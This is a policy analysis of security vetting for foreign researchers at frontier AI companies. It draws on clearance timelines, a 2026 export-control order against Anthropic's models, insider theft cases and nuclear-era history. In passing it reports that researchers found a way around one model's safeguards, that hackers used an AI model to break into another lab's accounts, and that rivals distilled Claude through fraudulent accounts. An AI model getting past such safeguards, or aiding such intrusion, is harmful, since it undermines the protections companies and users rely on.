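But both studies follow people who had already arrived. Between MacroPolo's two editions, the share of the world's top researchers working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. Much of the change seems to come from Chinese graduates who never left. A rule that made American labs less attractive could keep more of these graduates in China without lowering the stay rate.

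### How long clearances take

In 2025 DCSA reported that Top Secret cases took an average of about 243 days, or eight months, from the start of the process to the decision. Secret cases took between four and five months in late 2024. The government's long-standing targets are 114 days for Top Secret and 74 days for Secret. DCSA worked through much of its backlog during 2025, so waits may have shortened since.

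These averages cover only the fastest 90% of cases, and an applicant with parents in Chengdu and six years of work in Singapore is more likely than most to be in the slowest 10%. DCSA can grant interim clearance within weeks if the first record checks find nothing concerning, but foreign family ties can delay this.

### A company with 5,000 technical staff

Suppose the government requires all 5,000 technical staff at a frontier AI company to hold Top Secret clearances. Of these staff, 40% are non-citizens, including 800 permanent residents but no refugees or asylees, and a quarter of the citizens are naturalised. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual lab.

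| Group | Staff | Can apply for a clearance? | Foreign person under export law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens by birth | 2,250 | Yes | No |
| Naturalised citizens | 750 | Yes | No |
| Permanent residents | 800 | No | No |
| Staff on work visas | 1,200 | No | Yes |

The 2,000 non-citizens are ineligible to apply for a clearance. A few might qualify for a Limited Access Authorization, but it only allows access up to Secret, which wouldn't meet the rule.

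The company now has to clear the other 3,000. If one in ten would rather leave than apply, 2,700 applicants remain, and a security office that can prepare 225 files a month needs a year to submit them all. If an ordinary case takes eight months and the slowest tenth take sixteen, the first decisions arrive in month 9, the last ordinary ones in month 20, and the last slow ones in month 28. If officials refuse 3% of applicants, the company ends up with 2,619 cleared people, or 52% of its original staff.

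More investigators and a larger security office could shorten the 28 months considerably, but they wouldn't help the 2,000 ineligible staff. Some of the permanent residents would become eligible within a year or two by naturalising, but most of the staff on visas would first need a green card. The result depends far more on the assumed 40% than on anything DCSA does, and that assumption has the least evidence behind it. At 20% the company would lose 1,000 people at once, and at 60% it would lose 3,000.

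A rule based on export law would bar the 1,200 people on visas but let the permanent residents keep working (see the last column of the table). The US government used export law in June 2026, when it cut off foreign staff's access at one lab for the first time.

### Before the letter

Officials had already discussed barring foreign staff from advanced models that spring, while preparing an executive order on AI. A source told CNN that the idea came up in early discussions but never reached a draft (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). According to Just Security, citing the technology news site The Information, the proposal would have applied to foreign employees at US labs, and industry pushback kept it out of the order. OpenAI seems to have been part of that pushback. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the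 government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to another report from The Information cited in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

President Trump signed the order on June 2. It set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government powerful new models before release, and the director of the NSA decides which models are covered. According to the National Law Review, the order also specified that none of its provisions authorize compulsory licensing of AI models. NSPM-11 followed three days later and offered to help willing companies vet their staff. A foreign researcher at an American lab could reasonably have concluded that a ban was no longer being considered.

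On June 9 Anthropic launched two closely related models. Mythos 5, which is very good at finding weaknesses in software, went only to selected users. Fable 5 was a version for the general public with added safeguards. According to a New York Times report relayed by NDTV, researchers at Amazon then found what they considered a hole in those safeguards, and government officials who learned of it thought it was serious.

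### The letter of June 12

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need a licence to export the models anywhere or to transfer them to a foreign national inside the United States. The letter, which Reuters saw, threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

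The letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. NDTV reported that the White House gave executives less than 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic disputed the need for this because it believed the government was reacting to one narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

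The letter relied on two powers in export law, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence for specific exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considered it novel to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export, and found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person, whatever their country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter struck down.

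Anthropic's foreign staff lost access under the deemed-export rule, which put an engineer from Toronto working in San Francisco in the same position as a customer abroad. Officials did not have to find anything wrong with the engineer, and she had no questionnaire or interview. None of the published reasons for the letter concerns an employee.

It isn't entirely clear which employees the letter covered. Mayer Brown and Just Security both say it covered "foreign persons", which excludes permanent residents. Anthropic's statement uses the phrase "any foreign national", which in ordinary use includes them. In the invented company above, the two readings differ by 800 people.

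The distinction made no practical difference to customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. But a company knows roughly which of its employees are foreign, because US employers must record whether each new hire is a citizen, a permanent resident or someone with temporary permission to work. An order that covered only staff would have been much easier to obey, and the public might hardly have noticed it.

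### From the shutdown to July 1

Anthropic's representatives spent the weekend of June 13 and 14 in Washington. *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions* (Avcioglu, 2026) lists Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown among the negotiators. Other companies began to ask whether they might be next. In his message to OpenAI's staff that weekend, Kwon called the situation hard to read. Albergotti thought that applying the same rule to every lab might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them. This reflects the alarm at the time but goes too far, since companies can apply for licences and citizens can carry on working.

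On Monday, June 15, senior technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department. The talks on Monday and Tuesday produced no agreement. Cybersecurity specialists published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and within days it had more than 150 signatures.

The first relief came on June 26, when Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026), *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Many of them were Fortune 500 companies, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

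The second letter also exempted foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown, it did not exempt them for Fable 5. For four days, then, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use the more dangerous model but not the version with extra safeguards. This was most likely because the two sides were bargaining over which customers could have which product, and the deal for Mythos 5 also covered staff.

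Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. In a letter described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments covers hiring, vetting or travel. The ban on foreign staff had lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 for Fable 5, and it ended without anyone screening those staff.

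### What happened to the staff

The New York Times, whose reporters saw employees' private chats, provides the best record of what happened inside Anthropic. longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026) reproduces part of the article. Six days after the order, Anthropic's roughly 3,000 employees still had few answers, and some said they were in a holding pattern. Managers had first told them that the problem was foreign companies getting hold of the models, and later that it was a serious vulnerability. One employee asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Others worried about clients or the company's plan to go public.

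This is good evidence of disruption, but not of how the ban affected foreign staff in particular. The employees in the chats were upset that the government had pulled their company's main new products and might be singling it out. American staff had as much reason to be upset about that as foreign staff did. The published accounts also don't say whether American staff could keep using the two models internally when their foreign colleagues could not, which would have been the closest thing to a test of a citizenship rule.

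There are no figures for lost work. Anthropic hasn't said how many foreign employees lost access, and neither the news reports nor the lawyers' analyses identify a project that was delayed because of it. Any disruption was probably in safety testing. Just Security points out that employees who run safety tests on unreleased models need access to them, and that those tests can produce controlled information. If a foreign specialist ran the tests for biological weapons risks, someone else had to take over or the tests had to wait. This probably happened in some teams, but that is a guess, and many researchers could have worked on something else for the 14 days.

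None of the accounts reports a resignation over the ban. The only anecdote about hiring comes from PulseAugur's *Anthropic faces US model ban amid safety warnings*, which noted that John Jumper was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic during those same weeks. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, so his move shows that the company could still attract a famous scientist. It is weak evidence about foreign recruits, because Jumper is American and people at his level usually negotiate such moves over months.

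### What 18 days can and can't measure

The absence of known resignations during the 18-day ban is weak evidence that foreign researchers would accept a permanent rule. Researchers who disliked the ban would have needed time to find another job, and those on work visas would also have needed a sponsor. They could also see that talks were going on, so it made sense to wait.

The ban also burdened foreign staff differently than a clearance requirement would. They lost access to two models but kept their jobs, their salaries and the rest of their work, and they didn't have to disclose anything about their parents or holidays. A clearance requirement would shut non-citizens out for years and put naturalised citizens, whom the June letter didn't affect, through a long investigation. It would presumably also cover the whole industry, whereas in June an engineer who lost access could have moved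 to OpenAI or Google and worked on a comparable model the following month.

In one respect, the episode was probably more disruptive than a planned rule would be. Anthropic had less than two hours to comply. With a year's notice, it could have sorted its staff by citizenship status, applied for licences and moved people between teams, and most of its customers would never have lost service. The disruption that weekend came mainly from the speed and breadth of the order.

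Measuring the long-run effect would require private company records of how many foreign candidates applied and how many accepted offers before and after June, both at Anthropic and at labs that had received no letter. Even these records would not cover students in Beijing or Bangalore who were choosing where to do a doctorate that summer and will not apply to any lab until about 2031.

Employers might also cut back on hiring foreign citizens before their current foreign staff start to leave. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer who used to work in defence, described this pattern in IBM's *Anthropic dispute tests future of frontier AI access*. He recalled that defence companies found the overhead of employing foreign citizens so large that in practice they hired Americans almost exclusively, which left them with a smaller pool of talent. This is one person's recollection, and his employer sells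 AI and recruits worldwide. But if he is right, much of the loss would be people who were never interviewed, so a count of resignations would not include them.

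## What espionage and theft cases show about vetting

A rule that makes AI companies lose many of their foreign researchers would be justified only if it prevented some thefts. Only a few insider cases at these companies are public, and they don't include anyone who got away with it. But court papers describe some of these cases in enough detail to consider what might have stopped them.

### Linwei Ding at Google

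Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019. He became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. At Google, he developed software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account, and he continued for almost a year. The files described Google's chips and the software that makes them work together, rather than the weights of any model.

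The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists what prosecutors say Ding hid from Google. Less than a month after the copying began, the head of Rongshu, a new Chinese technology company, emailed him about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and in November 2023 he pitched it at an investor conference in Beijing. According to the indictment, he never told Google about either company. In early December, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office on three days. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at work. The indictment doesn't accuse him of hiding his whereabouts during the earlier, five-month stay.

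In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria found that proof insufficient and threw out those counts, but he let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing,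 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

So the courts have established that Ding, who wanted to get rich in China, committed theft, but not that he spied for the Chinese state. Senator Banks cited the espionage conviction in his October letter to the Pentagon, almost seven weeks after the judge had overturned it. The distinction matters for vetting, because an investigator in 2022 could have found a good deal by looking for an undeclared second job, but might have found nothing by looking for ties to a foreign government. It may matter little to Google, or to an American official worried about China's computing power. Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai promised to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found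 Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan is a Saudi citizen who had lived in the United States for 15 years and joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. FBI agents arrested him on October 9, 2026. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recording device in an executive conference room he was not authorized to enter, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*. No court has tested most of the prosecutors' claims about him. The only charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

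Prosecutors' filings describe Alfozan's foreign contacts. He exchanged frequent messages in 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who kept trying to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and Alfozan seemed to agree but said he would not leave until his stock vested. He also asked an internal OpenAI tool about meetings with a Saudi ministry and with HUMAIN, the Saudi state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. OpenAI has found no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

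Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. His lawyer told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of either, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors answered that they were still investigating. They say his computer held dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, many touching on possible trade secrets. A magistrate judge agreed on November 24 to release him on a $1 million bond, and jury selection is due to begin on January 20. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but Asianet Newsable noted that he did not call it state-sponsored.

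### Xuechen Li and xAI

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models. The company alleged that he sold about $7 million of its stock, copied confidential files and accepted a job at OpenAI. A federal judge soon barred him temporarily from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case proceeds and is not a finding that Li stole anything.

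In the xAI suit, by contrast, the alleged beneficiary was an American competitor. Such disputes are probably much more common than espionage, since engineers often change employers and rivals pay well for what they know. A clearance investigator's questions would not have revealed that an xAI engineer was about to leave for a local competitor.

### Nvidia's chief executive

People who propose vetting AI researchers don't usually have Nvidia in mind, though it designs most of the chips that frontier AI companies use. On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that had been accused of helping restricted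 chips reach China. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on November 8 and resigned four days later. According to Lau and colleagues, the board reinstated him by November 23, after President Trump had lobbied the directors.

The officials' reported conclusion is an intelligence assessment that no court has examined. According to Mint, an Nvidia spokesperson described the chief executive's dealings with her as ordinary and said that customers like Megaspeed received no trade secrets or information relevant to national security. Even so, the case is the clearest example here of the kind of relationship that contact reporting is meant to reveal. Under SEAD 3, a cleared executive could meet a foreign customer every week without reporting it, but would have to report the relationship if it became intimate.

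### Which measures could have mattered

The table gives a rough judgement for each case, taking the allegations against Alfozan and Li as true for the sake of argument.

| Case | Background check at hiring | Citizenship rule | Travel reporting | Contact reporting | Tighter access and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Unlikely to help | Would have excluded him | Might have helped | Might have helped | Most likely to help |
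| Alfozan | Unlikely to help | Would have excluded him until he naturalised | Little help | Might have helped | Most likely to help |
| Li | Unlikely to help | Beside the point | No help | No help | Most likely to help |
| Nvidia's chief executive | No help | No help, as he is a US citizen | Little help | Most likely to help | Little help |

The citizenship rule looks effective in the first two rows, because neither Ding nor Alfozan could have held a clearance or done a job that required one. A rule on "foreign persons", the category in export law, would have missed both men because they already had green cards when the conduct in question began. A nationality rule based on these cases would therefore have to require citizenship, which would also remove 800 permanent residents from the hypothetical company of 5,000 technical staff.

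Even the strict version only works until the person naturalises. Alfozan's lawyers told the court that he was close to becoming a citizen. Chenguang Gong was already a dual US and Chinese citizen when he took more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area. According to the Department of Justice, he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets about technology for detecting missile launches, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, almost four times Ding's sentence.

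A background check at hiring cannot detect problems that develop later. Ding had worked in the United States for years before he joined Google, and he started copying files three years after joining. Alfozan had studied at MIT and Berkeley, according to his LinkedIn profile, and had worked at Meta. If the friendship with the Saudi royal already existed in the summer of 2025, a government investigator might have learned about it, but a commercial screening firm almost certainly would not have. Continuous vetting would not have solved the timing problem either, because a job offer from Beijing does not appear in the records it covers.

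Reporting rules depend on people telling the truth. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad and limited network access for anyone travelling in China. Ding's employment agreement also barred outside work that conflicted with Google's business. According to prosecutors, he still didn't disclose his companies, so he might have answered falsely if Google had required another form.

Even a false answer is useful, because a lie about a trip is much easier to prove than the theft of a trade secret, and the lie alone can justify revoking someone's access. Under SEAD 3, Ding would have had to submit an itinerary for his five months in China and name the investors he planned to meet. The government could have compared his dates with airline and border records, which Google could not do. A colleague's report, which SEAD 3 also requires, might have exposed him too, because the person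 holding his badge (an intern, according to Mint) knew something was odd weeks before the company did.

Travel reports would probably have shown less in Alfozan's case. His lawyers said in a filing that he had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). Many people would make the trip every three months if their family lived in Riyadh and they could afford it, though it might look suspicious on a form. A security officer reading a thousand such itineraries would have no good reason to single his out. An honest report about the royal's repeated offers would have been much more useful. OpenAI could then have kept him away from its Saudi business or asked him what he planned to do.

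Tighter access would have hindered all three engineers without anyone having to judge their loyalty. Google's timeline is the best evidence for this. Ding copied files for nearly a year before anyone acted. When he uploaded more from China on December 2, 2023, Google noticed within six days, but he assured an investigator that he was not leaving and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. Google searched the record of his earlier uploads only after learning, around December 29, that he had appeared at the Beijing conference. A thorough search on December 8 would have found the uploads three weeks sooner, without a clearance, a travel form or a new law.

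OpenAI seems to have had similar weaknesses. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that employees had raised concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. The company kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and does not keep model weights in the shared one. The sources are anonymous and OpenAI has an obvious interest in defending its security, but both sides agree that ordinary employees could read a great deal.

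These measures would not have helped much at Nvidia. A chief executive needs to know about customers and products, and he can hardly restrict his own access to that information. He also outranks the security officer who would receive his report. Proposals aimed at research staff leave out executives, whom a foreign intelligence service would probably most like to meet.

### Spies who held clearances

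The best record of how well clearances work comes from people who passed the checks and then spied. PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security, has studied espionage by Americans for decades. Its 2017 report, Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, covers 209 people, most of whom held a clearance when they began spying. Most also volunteered to a foreign power rather than being recruited, and very few seem to have taken their jobs intending to spy. The rest turned to spying later because of debts, resentment, divided loyalties or a relationship, which is why a check at hiring catches so few of them.

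The best-known spies, Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, were both born in the United States and held the highest clearances. Ames spied for Moscow for about nine years and passed two polygraph tests during that time. Hanssen spied on and off for more than twenty years. A rule on citizenship, birthplace or family abroad would not have affected either man.

PERSEREC's work also provides some support for Guideline B. Herbig's earlier study, which covered cases up to 2007, found that about a third of American spies since 1990 were naturalised citizens, a much higher share than before, and that foreign ties and divided loyalties had become more common. But this does not establish the risk that any one immigrant poses, because that would require knowing how many naturalised citizens held similar jobs and never spied. The figures also cover only Americans, so they cannot show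 whether non-citizens are more dangerous.

The 209 cases also don't prove that clearances fail. People whom investigators turned away never got the chance to spy, so they don't appear in the data, and nobody knows how many others decided not to apply. The cases average about three a year, and several million Americans held clearances for most of the period, so the known rate was roughly one spy per million holders a year. A rate this low could mean that vetting works very well, that spies were always rare, or that many were never found.

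### Five agents among 5,000 employees

Because spies are rare, even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are agents of a foreign intelligence service. Its check flags 80% of agents and 5% of everyone else, which would be very good compared with known ways of judging future loyalty. The check flags four of the five agents and about 250 of the other 4,995 employees. If all we know about an employee is that the check flagged her, the chance that she is an agent is four in 254, or about 1.6%.

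A National Research Council panel made a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the lie-detector tests that some US agencies give to cleared staff. It imagined 10,000 employees with the same proportion of spies, ten in all. A polygraph set to catch eight of the ten would also fail 1,598 innocent people, or about 200 for each spy caught. If examiners required stronger signs of deception before failing someone, only about 40 innocent people would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The panel assumed a more accurate test than it thought likely in practice, yet still concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees.

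The assumption of five agents may be too high. If each of PERSEREC's spies had been active for ten years, known spies would have made up about one in 100,000 clearance holders at any time, a hundredth of the rate in the example. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would have a 5% chance of employing an agent, and across many such companies the check would flag more than 6,000 innocent people for each agent it found. Frontier AI companies could easily have a higher rate than the government as a whole, since they hold valuable secrets and have had weaker defences, but there is no public evidence on how much higher.

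If the check relies on family abroad, foreign property and trips to rival states, most of the 250 people wrongly flagged will be immigrants. Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 staff are non-citizens and that 200 of the false flags fall on them. One innocent non-citizen in ten would then be flagged, compared with about one citizen in sixty. Repeating the check every year would not fix this, because someone flagged for having parents in Shanghai will probably still have parents there the next year.

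### What a flag leads to

A security team can use the first check to decide whom to investigate further, rather than whom to fire, so these numbers don't make the check useless. Suppose the second review confirms three of the four flagged agents and wrongly implicates 2% of the 250 innocent people. The company would then have eight hard cases, three agents and five innocent employees, which is a manageable number. If each review takes 40 hours, reviewing all 254 people would take about 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five to six investigators. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could afford this.

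The second review has to bring in new information, though. If another official reads the same file and has the same concern about an engineer's parents in Shanghai, the review will mostly repeat the first result. Access logs would be much better. An investigator who finds that a flagged engineer has opened only the files she needs can close the case quickly, without asking about her relatives. Google, for example, had records of Ding's uploads the whole time. If logs are that informative, the company might do better to start with them.

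A 2% error rate in the second look is also optimistic for a system that, like SEAD 4, resolves doubts against the applicant. If reviewers could not clear 20% of the people they reviewed and restricted those people's access, about 50 innocent employees would lose work in order to catch the same three agents.

Vetting can also deter people, which the calculation leaves out. An engineer tempted to sell secrets may decide against it if she knows investigators will ask about her foreign income, and a foreign intelligence service may not send an applicant whose story investigators could disprove. Deterring two of the five agents would be worth half as much as catching four, but it would not appear in any count of flags. The National Research Council's panel accepted that polygraphs might deter spies or prompt confessions even when the test was inaccurate, but it found little solid evidence of how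 often that happens.

The cases give mixed evidence on deterrence. The prospect of prison did not deter Ding, but he may have thought that nobody would catch him, and a regular interview about outside work might have changed his mind. A professional intelligence service is harder to deter. If it knows that the companies scrutinise people with Chinese relatives, it can look for an American-born engineer with gambling debts instead, so deterrence might change who spies more than it reduces the number of spies.

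### Thefts that need no employee

Some of the most serious known breaches at AI companies did not involve a disloyal employee. In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4, according to the same Reuters report. OpenAI maintained that the hacker reached only channels open to the whole company. In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared code repository. In late October another security firm, Cathedral Systems, claimed to have got into Anthropic's internal chat channels, where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic confirmed only the loss of business contacts and basic account records.

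Top Secret clearances would not have stopped Hacktron from breaking into OpenAI staff accounts. Vetting might even give a company false confidence if it led managers to trust a logged-in account because they trusted its owner.

Distillation bypasses staff more completely. A rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival never sees the original model's weights, but it can copy some of that model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The White House has since accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with American labs, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage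 convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The people asking the questions are customers, or pretend to be, so the defence is to spot suspicious accounts.

Insiders still matter, because distillation does not reveal how a company trained its model, and a hacker may not know which files are worth taking. They could also matter more over time, because foreign intelligence services will have more reason to approach employees as companies get better at keeping out hackers and fake customers. But a service that can get most of what it wants with a stolen password has little reason to risk an agent, so securing accounts is more urgent than vetting researchers.

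## What clearances did to nuclear and pathogen research

The US government has vetted civilian scientists in two fields long enough to leave a record of the effects. Nuclear weapons scientists have needed clearances since the Second World War, and since the early 2000s everyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens has had to pass an FBI check. The nuclear record is longer, but the pathogen record includes better measurements of the effects on research.

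### Émigrés in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, relied on scientists who would struggle to get an American clearance today. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, was born in Germany and became a US citizen only in 1941. Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first nuclear reactor while still an Italian citizen. He was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942 and needed official permission to travel between New York and Chicago for work.

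General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had his scientists investigated but overruled the investigators when he needed someone badly enough. In July 1943 he ordered them to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, despite their objections to his communist friends and relatives. Groves relied more on controlling information. He tried to let people know only what their jobs required. At Los Alamos, army censors read the mail, and staff could not travel far without permission. Oppenheimer persuaded him to let the laboratory's scientists discuss their work freely with one another, because they solved problems faster that way.

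Groves accepted the British government's assurance that the scientists who came from Britain were reliable. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933 and become a British citizen in 1942. MI5, the British security service, had reports of his politics, but British officials wanted his skills and let him work on the bomb. He had started passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941 and continued at Los Alamos and after the war. Reviews of his file never exposed him. American codebreakers eventually deciphered old Soviet messages that pointed to him, and he confessed in January 1950.

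A citizenship rule would have kept Fuchs and the rest of the British team out of Los Alamos, but not Theodore Hall, a young physicist from New York who offered the Soviets information about the bomb on his own initiative. Wilhelmy (1999), in *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, reported the view of the laboratory's Fellows, a group of its senior scientists, that apart from Fuchs the wartime leaks had passed from one US citizen to another. That view leaves out Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who spied from the Canadian part of the project, but it is still a good reason not to treat Fuchs as typical.

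### The Atomic Energy Acts and Oppenheimer

Congress put vetting into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the bomb programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also created a category called restricted data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of their fuel and the use of that fuel for power. The commission and its contractors could not give anyone access to this data until the FBI had investigated the person's character, associations and loyalty, and the commission had decided that access would not endanger national security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into nuclear power but still required an investigation before anyone could have access to restricted data. By then Congress had moved most of the routine investigations from the FBI to the civil service.

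Unlike with most classified information, no official has to decide to classify restricted data. On the government's reading of the acts, a private physicist who works out a bomb design with her own money has produced restricted data, even if she has never had a government contract. No law treats an AI company's training methods this way, and whether Congress could pass one is a separate legal question.

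The commission used its power over clearances against Oppenheimer himself. In December 1953 it suspended his clearance, and a three-member board held a hearing the following spring. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his access, and the commission agreed by four to one. Some of the evidence would still count against an applicant today, such as the false account he gave army security officers in 1943 of a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviets. But the commission knew about this when it reviewed his file in 1947 and left his clearance in place. Since then he had argued against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and had made an enemy of Lewis Strauss, the commission's new chairman. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the Secretary of Energy annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

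British officials gave Fuchs the benefit of the doubt because they needed him. The American commission resolved doubts against Oppenheimer while he was giving unwelcome advice. Stricter standards would have made the first mistake less likely but the second more likely. The two cases don't show how often such mistakes happen, and nobody can tell how American weapons research would have gone if Oppenheimer had kept advising on it.

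The treatment of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, did clearer harm. The government withdrew his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties and then prevented him from leaving the country for about five years. He went to China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles, which was the kind of help American officials had excluded him to prevent.

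### Recruitment after the Wen Ho Lee case

The best-documented recruitment problem at the weapons laboratories began in 1999. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen, held a clearance and worked on nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos. CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs* reports that the laboratory fired him that year on suspicion of spying for China and that he spent nine months in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. They dropped all but one of 59 charges of mishandling nuclear weapons data, and he admitted downloading classified data improperly.

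The restrictions that followed mostly affected foreign staff without clearances, although the suspect was a cleared citizen. Los Alamos then had 459 foreign nationals in technical posts, as staff, postdoctoral researchers or students, all of whom did only unclassified research. According to Wilhelmy, the laboratory temporarily stopped foreign nationals from working, barred some from their offices, and declined to renew some postdoctoral appointments under new criteria. Some of the best staff scientists stopped recruiting foreigners because they couldn't promise them a future.

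Wilhelmy also reports that in February 1999 Los Alamos chose five top candidates, all foreign nationals, for its most prestigious postdoctoral fellowships. Three turned the offer down, one each from Russia, China and India. The top two told their sponsors at the laboratory that they did so because of the situation there. The laboratory could not easily replace such people with Americans. When it advertised a postdoctoral post in nuclear materials, none of the 24 applicants was a US citizen.

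Two people's stated reasons are better evidence than a guess about their motives, but two is a small sample, and the Fellows were arguing against new restrictions. Individual scientists gave similar accounts. Joe Thompson, a Los Alamos physicist whose work was unclassified, told The Christian Science Monitor (*After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs*) that a foreign scientist had left his team because he no longer felt comfortable. Thompson also had to withdraw an offer to a postdoctoral candidate he had spent almost a year recruiting. But the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the director of Livermore, another weapons laboratory, said in June 1999 that none of its 7,000 employees had quit over the suspicions, although he was worried about morale. Three months was not long for people with houses and pensions to leave, but these accounts suggest that the first losses were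 among recruits.

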